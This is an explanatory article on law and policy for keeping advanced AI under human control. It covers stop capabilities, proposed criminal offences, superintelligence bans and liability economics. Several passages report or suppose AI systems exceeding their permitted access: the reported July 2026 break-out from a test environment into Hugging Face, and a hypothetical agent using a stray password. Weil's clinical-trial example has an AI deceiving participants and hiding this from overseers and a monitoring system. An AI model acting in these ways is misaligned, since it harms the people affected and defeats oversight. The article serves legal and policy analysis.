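# Keeping advanced AI under human control without new criminal offences

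## What human control of AI means, and what criminal law does

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to direct, modify, interrupt and shut down an AI system reliably. Control is rarely a problem with most software, because whoever runs a program can close it. But AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, often across computers that belong to several companies. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and into the computers of another firm, Hugging Face. Legislators and scholars disagree about how the law should manage the risk that such systems act against human wishes, including what criminal law can do and how soon lawmakers should use it.

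### Control and its loss

Control is usually defined by its loss. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that makers of the most advanced models can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It lists loss of control as one of four specified risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and large-scale manipulation, and describes it as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it names include deception, self-replication, resistance to a change of goals, and misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something other than what people intended. Because the definition includes the word "reliably", people do not control a system by this definition if it stops only nine times out of ten, or only when it has nothing left to finish.

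Directing, modifying, interrupting and shutting down an AI are different acts. For example, a travel company might use an AI assistant to handle refunds. The company directs the assistant if it tells it to refund only tickets less than thirty days old and the assistant complies. It modifies the assistant by changing the model or the software around it. It interrupts the assistant by pausing it mid-task or removing one permission, such as access to the payment account, with the option of letting it resume. It shuts the assistant down by stopping it from running altogether.

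Withdrawing a model from the market is a separate commercial and legal step by the supplier. Customers lose access, but the supplier may keep running the model internally, and anyone who has downloaded a copy still has it. None of these acts recovers the refunds that the assistant has already paid.

The fastest way to stop a system is not always the best. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of a chemical plant, where cutting the power mid-reaction can cause the explosion or gas release that the operator wanted to avoid. Trained staff have to shut the plant down in a set order. Stopping an AI system can pose a milder version of this problem, because it may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already on their way to other machines.

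Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject rarely say what control is before they discuss losing it. They define it as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, rather than as control over the machine. On that definition, people can lose control even though no AI system has gained any, for instance if automated systems disrupt a food supply that nobody can then repair. A stop button might be of little help in such a case. The narrower definition, control over the machine, leaves such cases out, but it lets a court or an inspector check whether the system did what the responsible person told it to do and whether it stopped.

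Chin and colleagues observe that control comes in degrees and is always held by someone, and this applies to both definitions. A company that built a model may be able to shut it down wherever the company hosts it, while a business customer can only end its own use and a member of the public can only close the window.

According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced an older phrase, "meaningful human control", in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, and by 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu take it to require that people understand how a system reaches its decisions, that they can step in effectively, and that responsibility for the outcome can be traced to a human being. They also report that no definition is generally accepted. The responsibility requirement connects control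 to criminal law, because it is hard to blame a person for what a machine did if they had no power over it, and much easier if they had that power and neglected to use it.

### Models, agents and the companies behind them

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers. Training sets those numbers. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, which happens every time someone sends it a question. Halting inference stops the model from doing anything, but the file remains, and whoever holds it can start the model again.

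A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the models that qualify keep changing, the term is hard to write into a rule. In 2025, the experts who drafted the European Commission's chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples; by June 2026, Anthropic was selling a more capable class of model. The AI Act presumes that a model is subject to the strictest duties if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. The drafters had in mind some five to fifteen companies, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years, most of them far less capable than frontier models.

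An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, file system, payment service or email account. If a patient asks an agent to tell her dentist that she cannot come on Tuesday, it looks up the dentist's email address, writes the message and sends it. A chatbot would draft the message and leave her to send it.

Even so, as Perez points out, the model at the centre of the agent only produces text that amounts to a request. An ordinary program that holds the password to the email account carries out the request. This gives people a second place to intervene. Whatever the model produces, they can revoke the password, close the account or cut the connection, unless the agent has found a way around these measures.

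The company that builds a model or system is its developer, and the company that puts it to use is its deployer. These are often different companies. For example, a bank may build a customer service agent on a model rented from a laboratory and run it in a third company's data centre. Each of the three can then stop part of the operation, but Perez argues that none of them can stop all of it, and that no single body, public or private, has the authority to do so.

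### What makes a rule criminal

A criminal offence is a wrong that the law defines in advance and that the state usually prosecutes. The prosecutor has to prove that the accused did the forbidden thing, and usually also that they had a guilty mind. Depending on the offence, this may mean intending the result, knowing that it would follow, or seeing a risk and taking it anyway. Some offences, many of them minor or regulatory, need no guilty mind and are called strict-liability offences. English and American courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the prosecutor provides it, the court convicts and punishes the accused. Even when the punishment is a fine, the conviction carries public blame that a bill for the same amount would not.

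Most existing powers to stop dangerous activity rest on legal instruments other than criminal law. An administrative duty is an obligation that a regulator enforces through orders and civil fines, without a criminal conviction. The regulator often does not need to find anyone blameworthy and can act because equipment is substandard or a danger exists. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded two models of the Boeing 737 by emergency order, and no prosecutor had to prove a case first. A stop order is a binding instruction from an authority or a court to interrupt, restrict or withdraw an AI system.

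In a civil claim for damages, an injured person sues for money and in general has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can grant one before any harm has happened, and disobeying it can bring separate penalties. Under American workplace safety law, as Perez describes it, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an injunction. Under the Clean Air Act, the US environmental regulator may issue an order itself where a lawsuit is impracticable, effective for up to sixty days.

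These instruments can all apply to the same conduct. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. The company pleaded guilty and accepted a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, American courts sent one employee to prison for 40 months and another for 84, and car owners obtained a civil settlement of about $10 billion. Criminal law can also apply before harm occurs, because a legislature can make it a crime to attempt something or to create a danger. But a conviction comes only after a trial or a guilty plea, and it does not itself shut down any system.

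Volkswagen's cars could not be prosecuted for running the code that its staff had put into them, and at present neither can an AI system, even one that takes steps nobody chose. Only a legal person can stand trial, and legal persons are human beings and certain bodies, such as companies, to which the law has given that status. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, states that AI systems "do not currently have separate legal personality", and that nobody can therefore sue or prosecute them. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) notes that extending the status to AI would be unprecedented.

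The Law Commission did not rule out granting AI systems legal personality. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, it thought it unclear whether any current system was advanced enough to warrant the status, but expected the option to come up more and more. Legal personality alone would not settle how criminal law could apply to an AI system. Although a company has no mind, courts can attribute to it what its senior managers knew and intended, and it has money to pay a fine. An AI system owns nothing, and no court has worked out what would count as its intention.

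This leaves the people and companies around the system as possible defendants. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, believes English private law can hold people and businesses liable for harm linked to the use of AI, even though the AI itself bears no responsibility. In a criminal case, however, if a system has done something that neither its developer nor its deployer asked for or foresaw, a prosecutor may be able to show the harm and still lack a defendant with a guilty mind.

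### Four questions about a stop

A stop capability is the technical means to interrupt, restrict or shut down a running AI system. It is popularly called a "kill switch", a term that often also covers a public power to order its use. Perez objects to the term because it makes stopping a system sound like a matter of fitting the right device. He says stopping also depends on rules and institutions, and he uses four questions to assess any arrangement for stopping a machine. His simplest example is the red button on an escalator.

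| Question | What it covers | The escalator |
|---|---|---|
| What means exist? | What someone can halt, from where, how quickly and with what side effects | Marked buttons beside the steps; the stop is immediate and generally safe |
| Who has authority? | Who may stop what, on what conditions and over whose objection | Anyone present |
| What evidence triggers a stop? | The signs that are enough to justify stepping in | A danger in plain view |
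| Whose knowledge counts? | Whose judgement can start, confirm or contest a stop | Anyone's; no training is necessary |

Better answers would be hard to find, and the stop can still fail. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, outside Boston. The steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his neck. Braddish's *Escalator accident* describes surveillance video in which more than a dozen people walk past. According to Perez, two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on. The first emergency call came after roughly 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. No rider pressed the stop button in more than twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

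The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders that anyone may press the button. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time somebody stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider just ahead stopped it and that the trapped person's hand was injured. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign led to the quicker response, but they show how much can depend on whether a bystander thinks of the button.

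Letting anyone stop an escalator carries a risk, because a sudden stop can throw riders off their feet. For years Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. London's railway byelaws make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to set off an emergency system "without reasonable cause". This offence deters needless stops, but it does nothing to get people to press the button when somebody is in danger.

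An AI agent is harder to stop than an escalator. The means of stopping it are spread over several companies, the authority to do so is divided or missing, and the firm that profits from keeping the system running holds most of the evidence. Knowledge of the danger is divided among the developer, deployer and user. Unlike an escalator, a capable agent may also work around the stop or tamper with the evidence that would justify stopping it.

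Some legislators and scholars want to address this risk with new criminal offences. Others take the control-first view that the law should secure human control of AI through regulation, engineering and institutions before it creates new crimes.

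## Proposals for new criminal offences

People who want new offences point to a gap in the existing ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did things that could have sent a human intruder to prison. But an AI system cannot stand trial, and no employee had ordered the break-in. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) calls the conduct criminal in substance but unreachable in law. Hugging Face did not sue but partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Slabe wants a criminal court to be able to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, and says that no court currently can.

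### Failing to prevent harm

Companies can already commit crimes, but a court usually has to find a human wrongdoer first. In the United States, a company is liable for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their work and for its benefit, under a doctrine called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). In England, a company is liable if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within their authority. Both rules require a person with a guilty mind, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager.

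For a few crimes, British law has failure-to-prevent offences, which a company commits when harm occurs and it cannot prove that it took reasonable precautions. For example, section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 makes a large organisation guilty if someone associated with it, such as an employee, commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures in place to prevent fraud. Similar offences cover bribery and tax evasion. The burden of proof falls on the company because it holds the evidence.

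Parliament could not simply extend section 199 to AI agents, because somebody must still have committed fraud, and fraud requires dishonesty. Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, therefore replaces the underlying crime with harm. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant company developed and deployed the system. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

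In a hypothetical case, a company called Larkfield builds an AI agent and uses it in its own purchasing department. An employee asks the agent to speed up a late delivery of machine parts. The agent finds a haulier's password in an old email, logs in to the haulier's booking system and moves Larkfield's crate to the front of the queue. This displaces a refrigerated load of vaccines, which spoils in a warehouse. The loss is £4 million, which exceeds the example's statutory threshold of £1 million.

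The prosecutor begins with the harm. The haulier's logs show the login and the changed booking, and the vaccine maker's records show the loss. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the agent knew it had no permission, or that the login would meet the definition of a hacking offence. Next, the prosecutor has to connect Larkfield to the agent. Slabe defines deployment to include internal use, so it would not help Larkfield to argue that it never released the agent to anyone.

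Larkfield now has to prove its defence. If its records show that the agent had already used a stray password in a trial two months earlier, that an engineer reported this, and that a manager postponed the repair to meet a deadline, the court would probably convict. But suppose Larkfield had removed passwords from every mailbox the agent could read, tested it for this behaviour, and installed an alarm that paused it at any unfamiliar login. If the agent got past all this through an undiscovered flaw in a supplier's software, Larkfield would have a good defence. The vaccine maker could still sue for its £4 million.

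If a supermarket rented the agent from Larkfield and the same thing happened there, Larkfield could still be a defendant, since releasing a system publicly also counts as deployment. Slabe's wording would exclude the supermarket because it did not develop the agent. This limit is significant because the deployer often decides which accounts and passwords an agent can reach.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would revise the old doctrine instead. Under his proposal, which Slabe summarises, an AI's conduct would count as a company's own if the company controls the AI and benefits from what it does. The agent would in effect be an employee, so its login to the haulier's system would count as Larkfield's and the ordinary law on hacking would apply.

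Slabe calls this an elegant repair but prefers a new offence, partly because Diamantis's rule ignores the company's precautions. Larkfield would be equally guilty whether it had been careful or careless, since its agent did the same thing either way. A guilty mind would also be difficult to prove. Diamantis would let courts infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, but a pattern may be hard to prove, and Larkfield's agent may have misused a password only once. Prosecutors would also have to fit the agent's behaviour to the elements of a crime written for human beings. Slabe's offence requires them to prove only the harm and its connection to the company's system.

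Slabe also considers convicting companies regardless of how careful they were. Gabriel Weil has argued for such a rule in civil law, under which developers would pay for any damage their systems caused, much as the keeper of a wild animal does. Slabe is sympathetic to this rule for compensation, but thinks that a criminal conviction of a company that can prove it did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express, and might deter useful work. American courts have largely limited criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

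Slabe's offence would fit most easily into British law, but American law has similar offences. The Supreme Court has twice upheld convictions of senior officers for violations that their employees had committed, whether or not the officers knew of them, first in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and again in *United States v. Park* (1975). An officer could avoid conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and TD Bank pleaded guilty to this in 2024.

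A new criminal offence has to offer something that a civil fine or damages do not. Slabe sees public condemnation as the main addition. Damages transfer money without declaring that anyone did wrong, and better reporting rules would reveal more about an incident without condemning it. A conviction can also support an order to withdraw a model or withhold one of its capabilities, and the court can put the company on probation and make it build a compliance programme under supervision. But a regulator with suitable powers could order a withdrawal without a conviction, so condemnation is the hardest of these to get by other means.

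A conviction would affect managers indirectly, by putting the shareholders' capital and the officers' careers and reputations at risk. Slabe does not propose prison for the officers of AI companies, though the workplace manslaughter offences that Slabe helped introduce in Australia included prison terms of up to 25 years for officers where negligence causes a death. Slabe expects few convictions but hopes that the prospect of one would change how companies behave.

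### Punishing the danger before the harm

Slabe's proposed offence requires serious harm. If the haulier had noticed the changed booking and restored it within the hour, Larkfield would have committed no offence, however careless it had been. An endangerment offence does not require harm, because the crime is creating the danger. Drunk driving, for example, is an offence even if the driver gets home safely.

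In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, Sachoulidou (2024) explains why some criminal lawyers want to use this type of offence for AI. So many people design, train, sell, monitor and use a system that a court may be unable to identify the mistake that caused the harm. Criminal negligence does not solve this problem, because it depends on what a particular person could have foreseen, and a system that learns may do something that none of them could have foreseen. However, Sachoulidou notes that if someone is legally responsible for monitoring a system and interrupting it when it goes wrong, a court can blame them for failing to step in, but only if they had real control over events and enough time to act.

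One response is to accept the gap. Under the doctrine of permissible risk, the law allows some dangerous activities because society benefits from them, and it does not punish the harm that remains when everyone has taken proper care. For example, people die in car accidents for which no driver or manufacturer is criminally liable. By the same reasoning, if Larkfield had followed the best current practice and the vaccines had spoiled anyway, criminal law would treat the loss as an accepted risk of using agents. Legislators should reconsider this approach if the precautions prove less effective than assumed. Sachoulidou suggests that manufacturers might also have to monitor their systems after sale, especially systems they continue to update.

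Both this doctrine and Slabe's offence let a careful company go free, but they differ when the evidence is unclear. In an ordinary negligence trial, the prosecution has to prove that the company was careless, so poor records may help the company. Slabe would make the company prove that it was careful, which would be hard with poor records.

Sachoulidou sees two drawbacks in relying on permissible risk. Victims would have to put up with some harm without redress, and legislators would have to decide how much risk is acceptable before people are used to AI or its risks.

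The alternative is an endangerment offence. One version, which Sachoulidou takes from the German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf and others, would make it a crime to release an AI system that can go on learning without limit and lacks sufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a programmer's work caused a later harm, such as a spoiled vaccine, because the offence would be complete when the company released the system. A fine for the same release would normally fall on the company, whereas the people who approved it could face criminal trial, even if the system had not yet hurt anyone.

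Sachoulidou doubts that such an offence would be good for innovation, since a system's ability to learn also allows it to improve. It could also lead to too many crimes on the statute book, when criminal law is meant to support other rules rather than replace them. It is also unclear who should write the offence. Most EU member states do not produce AI systems and may lack the expertise. The EU can harmonise criminal law only in limited circumstances, such as for serious cross-border crime or in areas where it has already harmonised the underlying rules. On a cautious reading of its powers, it would also need evidence that those rules were failing because they lacked criminal penalties, and Sachoulidou thinks it is too early to conclude that for most AI systems.

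Even so, Sachoulidou concludes in favour of legislating. The AI Act comes first, because it helps settle which risks are acceptable, and criminal law follows to maintain public trust in those standards. That order matters for the dispute over new crimes because a court can hardly decide whether safeguards were "sufficient" until someone has defined the term.

### The House of Lords and unsafe chatbots

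On March 18, 2026, the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, approved amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that generates certain content. *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a briefing by the law firm RPC, lists the content the offence would cover. For adult users, this is content that promotes terrorism, violence, or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, it also includes content that the Online Safety Act 2023 treats as harmful to children, including pornography, bullying, and encouragement of suicide, self-injury or eating disorders.

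Companies would have to assess the risks of a chatbot and deal with those they could identify before making it available to the public in the UK. Penalties would include fines and up to five years in prison. The possibility of prison exposes individuals to punishment in a way that Slabe's proposal does not.

The government objected to the method and preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, which a regulator enforces, to AI services. Both sides wanted companies to make chatbots safer, so their dispute is an example of the wider disagreement over whether to use new crimes or administrative duties. In June, RPC expected the government to resist the amendments in the House of Commons and saw no immediate risk to developers. The outcome is unclear from the briefing, which describes the Commons vote as still to come but also refers to a "Crime and Policing Act 2026", the name the bill would take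 once passed.

American prosecutors have meanwhile tried to use existing offences. After a gunman attacked Florida State University, prosecutors in Florida issued criminal subpoenas to OpenAI and began investigating whether the company could be liable for information its chatbot gave him. The state's attorney general said a person who had done what the chatbot did would face a murder charge. To charge the company, however, prosecutors would still have to overcome the lack of a guilty mind.

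### Bans on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. They want to make it a crime to build superintelligence, hypothetical AI that would far surpass human reasoning.

The bill's sponsors base their argument largely on AI companies' own statements. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes in its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause work if their technology outpaced their safeguards. The sponsors say that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these statements, and that the bill would hold them to it. Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck. The sponsors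 also cite the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, required only that a system match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or be easy to modify so that it did. A system that matched people at many tasks but beat them at few would have met the earlier definition, but not the performance test in the later one.

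The bill also covers systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill lists six of these, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors' announcement also mentions systems that can subvert shutdown commands, so the ban is partly about human control.

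These words would apply to many people. "Fund" could cover an investor, and "possess" could cover someone who keeps a downloaded copy of a model and never runs it. The ban could also apply immediately, since the sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and automate research. The argument against new offences is partly about whether this makes the bill too broad.

Separately, the bill would pause work on systems whose training used 10^25 or more operations, a threshold also used in the AI Act. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before releasing a system to the public. Much of the bill is therefore ordinary regulation backed by criminal penalties.

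The penalties are the heaviest among these proposals. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to *Reason*, prosecutors would have to prove only recklessness, not intent. In their announcement, the sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a trade publication, explains as forced dissolution and the permanent end of the company's business. A rich company can pay a fine and keep operating, but dissolution would prevent that, and managers would have to serve their own prison sentences. Dissolution would leave no company for a court to reform, though the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

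Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety team who says that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027. In November, Casar was already discussing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

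In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), the British Labour MP Alex Sobel also called for a law making it illegal to pursue superintelligence and a regulatory regime to monitor development and enforce the ban. The campaign group ControlAI then drafted a bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Sobel was due to present it on September 8, 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* confirms that it reached Parliament.

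ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligent systems and create powers to monitor and control them. The aim in its opening clause is "effective prevention" within the United Kingdom, and ControlAI says the bill would also restrict the precursors of superintelligence. Sobel has tabled a separate kill-switch amendment, which defines superintelligence partly by a system's ability to escape human oversight. This definition is tied more closely to control than the American one, which compares systems with human performance.

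Sobel presents superintelligence as a threat to national security and wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. More than 125 parliamentarians back ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The bill has little chance of passing because it is a private member's bill, which a backbench politician introduces without the government's support. Members often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

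## The argument for putting control before punishment

The control-first view is about the order in which lawmakers should act, so its supporters need not oppose new crimes altogether.

The argument has four premises. Punishment comes after harm, and some harm may be irreversible. Fault is hard to prove when nobody foresaw what a system would do and several companies helped to build and run it. Companies that fear prosecution may not disclose their accidents. Finally, an inspector can check, before anything goes wrong, whether a company can stop its system.

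Perez comes closest to holding the whole view. He expects that people will have to stop misaligned systems and wants the law for doing so put in place now, starting with a duty on companies to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each site where someone could halt it. An American executive order of June 2026 did roughly the opposite. It told federal prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but left open who may order a company to halt a system. Perez describes the order's only firm power to interrupt as "retrospective and criminal".

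Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung take a similar view of civil claims. Weil (2024), who disagrees with them, writes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that they see damages mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. *AI Criminal Liability Still Controversial, Experts*, an automated summary of a news report by AI News, says legal experts consider a comprehensive regulatory system more important than criminal charges. The summary names none of these experts and gives little of their reasoning, so it is weak evidence of what lawyers think.

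Australia is moving towards creating a new crime. On November 10, 2026, a government review of how the country would handle an AI-driven cyber incident recommended failure-to-prevent liability for AI models. Yeh An-ting reports in *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪* (2026) that the government has promised to carry out all 18 of the review's recommendations. As in Slabe's proposal, prosecutors would start from the harm the model did rather than from an underlying crime.

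### Harm too large to pay for

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) named four things that should decide whether the law sets safety rules in advance or awards damages after harm occurs. They are whether the authorities or the people running an activity know more about its risks, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each method costs to administer.

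In a later book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) used these factors to explain existing rules. A fire in a cinema could kill more people than the owner could compensate, so the state requires marked exits and sprinklers. Most drivers can pay for the accidents they cause, often through insurance, and putting a police officer in every car would be far too expensive, so the law relies more on penalties and damages.

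The factor most directly relevant to catastrophic AI risk is the owner's inability to pay. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs a system that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The company could halve that chance by spending $200 million a year. If the disaster happened, the victims could collect at most $50 billion.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Yearly saving |
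|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster in a year | 0.1% | 0.05% | |
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Company's expected payment | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

The precaution costs $200 million and gains society $500 million a year. But it saves the company only $25 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. The threat of damages would make the precaution worth buying only for a company with at least $400 billion, because 0.05% of $400 billion is $200 million.

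In an essay for Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get beyond that point.

A penalty for skipping the precaution can be much smaller and still deter the company. If a regulator checked every year, any fine above $200 million would be enough. If inspectors caught the omission only one year in four, the fine would have to exceed $800 million, which the company could still pay. Shavell concludes more generally that when an act seldom leads to harm, a party needs far greater assets to be deterred by a penalty for the harm than by a penalty for the act.

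This gap exists only when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Larkfield, the hypothetical company whose agent spoiled £4 million worth of vaccines, could probably pay for all of them, so the prospect of damages would give it a good reason to be careful. The first premise therefore supports early rules on catastrophic risks much more strongly than early rules on everyday accidents.

### Fear of punishment

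Supporters of new criminal offences can reply that the threat of punishment also prevents harm, because people change their behaviour to avoid being punished. Slabe's proposal depends on this deterrent effect, which is how most criminal law prevents crime.

In the example, however, no penalty on the company after the disaster would help. A criminal fine would come out of the same $50 billion as the damages. Dissolving the company would take nothing more from shareholders who had already lost everything.

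Prison is different, because managers would serve the sentence themselves. Suppose a manager would certainly receive 20 years, the maximum in the bill by Sanders and Casar, if the disaster happened. A 0.1% chance of that sentence amounts to about seven days of expected imprisonment for each year the system runs, and the precaution would remove about half of that. Many managers would dread prison more than a seven-day expected sentence would warrant, so the threat might still have some effect. But the threat depends on a trial being possible, and Weil points out that a large enough catastrophe could leave the legal system unable to function.

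### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil's civil alternative begins with strict liability, under which developers pay for harm however careful they were. He prefers this to negligence because a company can usually defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it followed established safety practice. That practice may be inadequate, since nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, and strict liability gives companies a reason to look for something better. Slabe's offence would have the same weakness as negligence, because a company could avoid conviction by proving that its precautions were reasonable.

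Strict liability alone would not close the gap, because the company's $25 million saving already assumes that it pays without proof of fault. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes charging companies for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

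Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. A court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

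In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one victim should receive:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that the company could not pay for. C_P is this victim's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total expected harm that the company could pay for. E_P measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, E_P is 1; if they would reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure across all the injuries the company could pay for.

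The last fraction deals with a problem that Weil concedes in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Companies could learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. He therefore wants the largest awards to go to victims of accidents with causes similar to those of the feared catastrophe.

Weil wants companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. For the company with $50 billion, the harm it could never pay for averages $950 million a year, which is the $1 billion in expected harm minus the $50 million that victims could expect to collect. If it has a near miss once every ten years on average, each one has to cost it $9.5 billion in punitive damages, which it can afford. Halving the risk would halve the award and save the company $475 million a year, plus the original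 $25 million. The company would then gain as much from the precaution as society does, and would buy it.

If near misses happen only once a century, the award for each has to be $95 billion, almost twice what the company owns. With the precaution, the correct award would fall to $47.5 billion, so the company would lose nearly everything either way. The precaution would save it only about $50 million a year, so it would again refuse to spend the $200 million.

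In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his scheme works badly when catastrophes are unlikely to give warning. This limit is serious because a system that hid its aims until it could do great harm would cause no earlier accident that revealed the danger. He adds that strict rules in one country could drive developers to another, and that the threat of damages has little influence on governments, which are often immune from lawsuits.

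American courts would also have to change their practice. They usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award large multiples of the ordinary damages. In the clinical trial, the multiple would be 200. Weil thinks state courts could make the change themselves, though legislation would be quicker and clearer. Juries would also have to estimate a risk such as the 0.2%. He replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and with less evidence because the system hasn't failed yet.

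Weil would also require companies to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A company could not deploy its system unless it found an affordable policy or persuaded its investors to set aside enough capital. An event notice from Harvard College (2026) shows that insurance was still part of his framework in February 2026. Weil calls this requirement a bit of a hybrid, and it brings his proposal closer to the control-first view, since somebody has to judge the system before the company can deploy it. But an insurer would limit its cover, and the company would still have little financial reason to prevent losses above that limit.

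### Finding someone at fault

Zhong Ruiyou, the chief prosecutor of Jinhua in eastern China, supports the second premise in *让人工智能在法治轨道上向善而行* (2026). Zhong argues that opaque algorithms make it hard to trace responsibility, and that developers, operators and users can each blame the others. This can leave nobody answerable for a risk that people can see. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has also warned that autonomous systems complicate liability. Galvez (2026), in *Malaysia digital minister weighs AI legal personality, stresses human accountability*, reports that he wants responsibility to remain with humans, in layers covering both developers and users.

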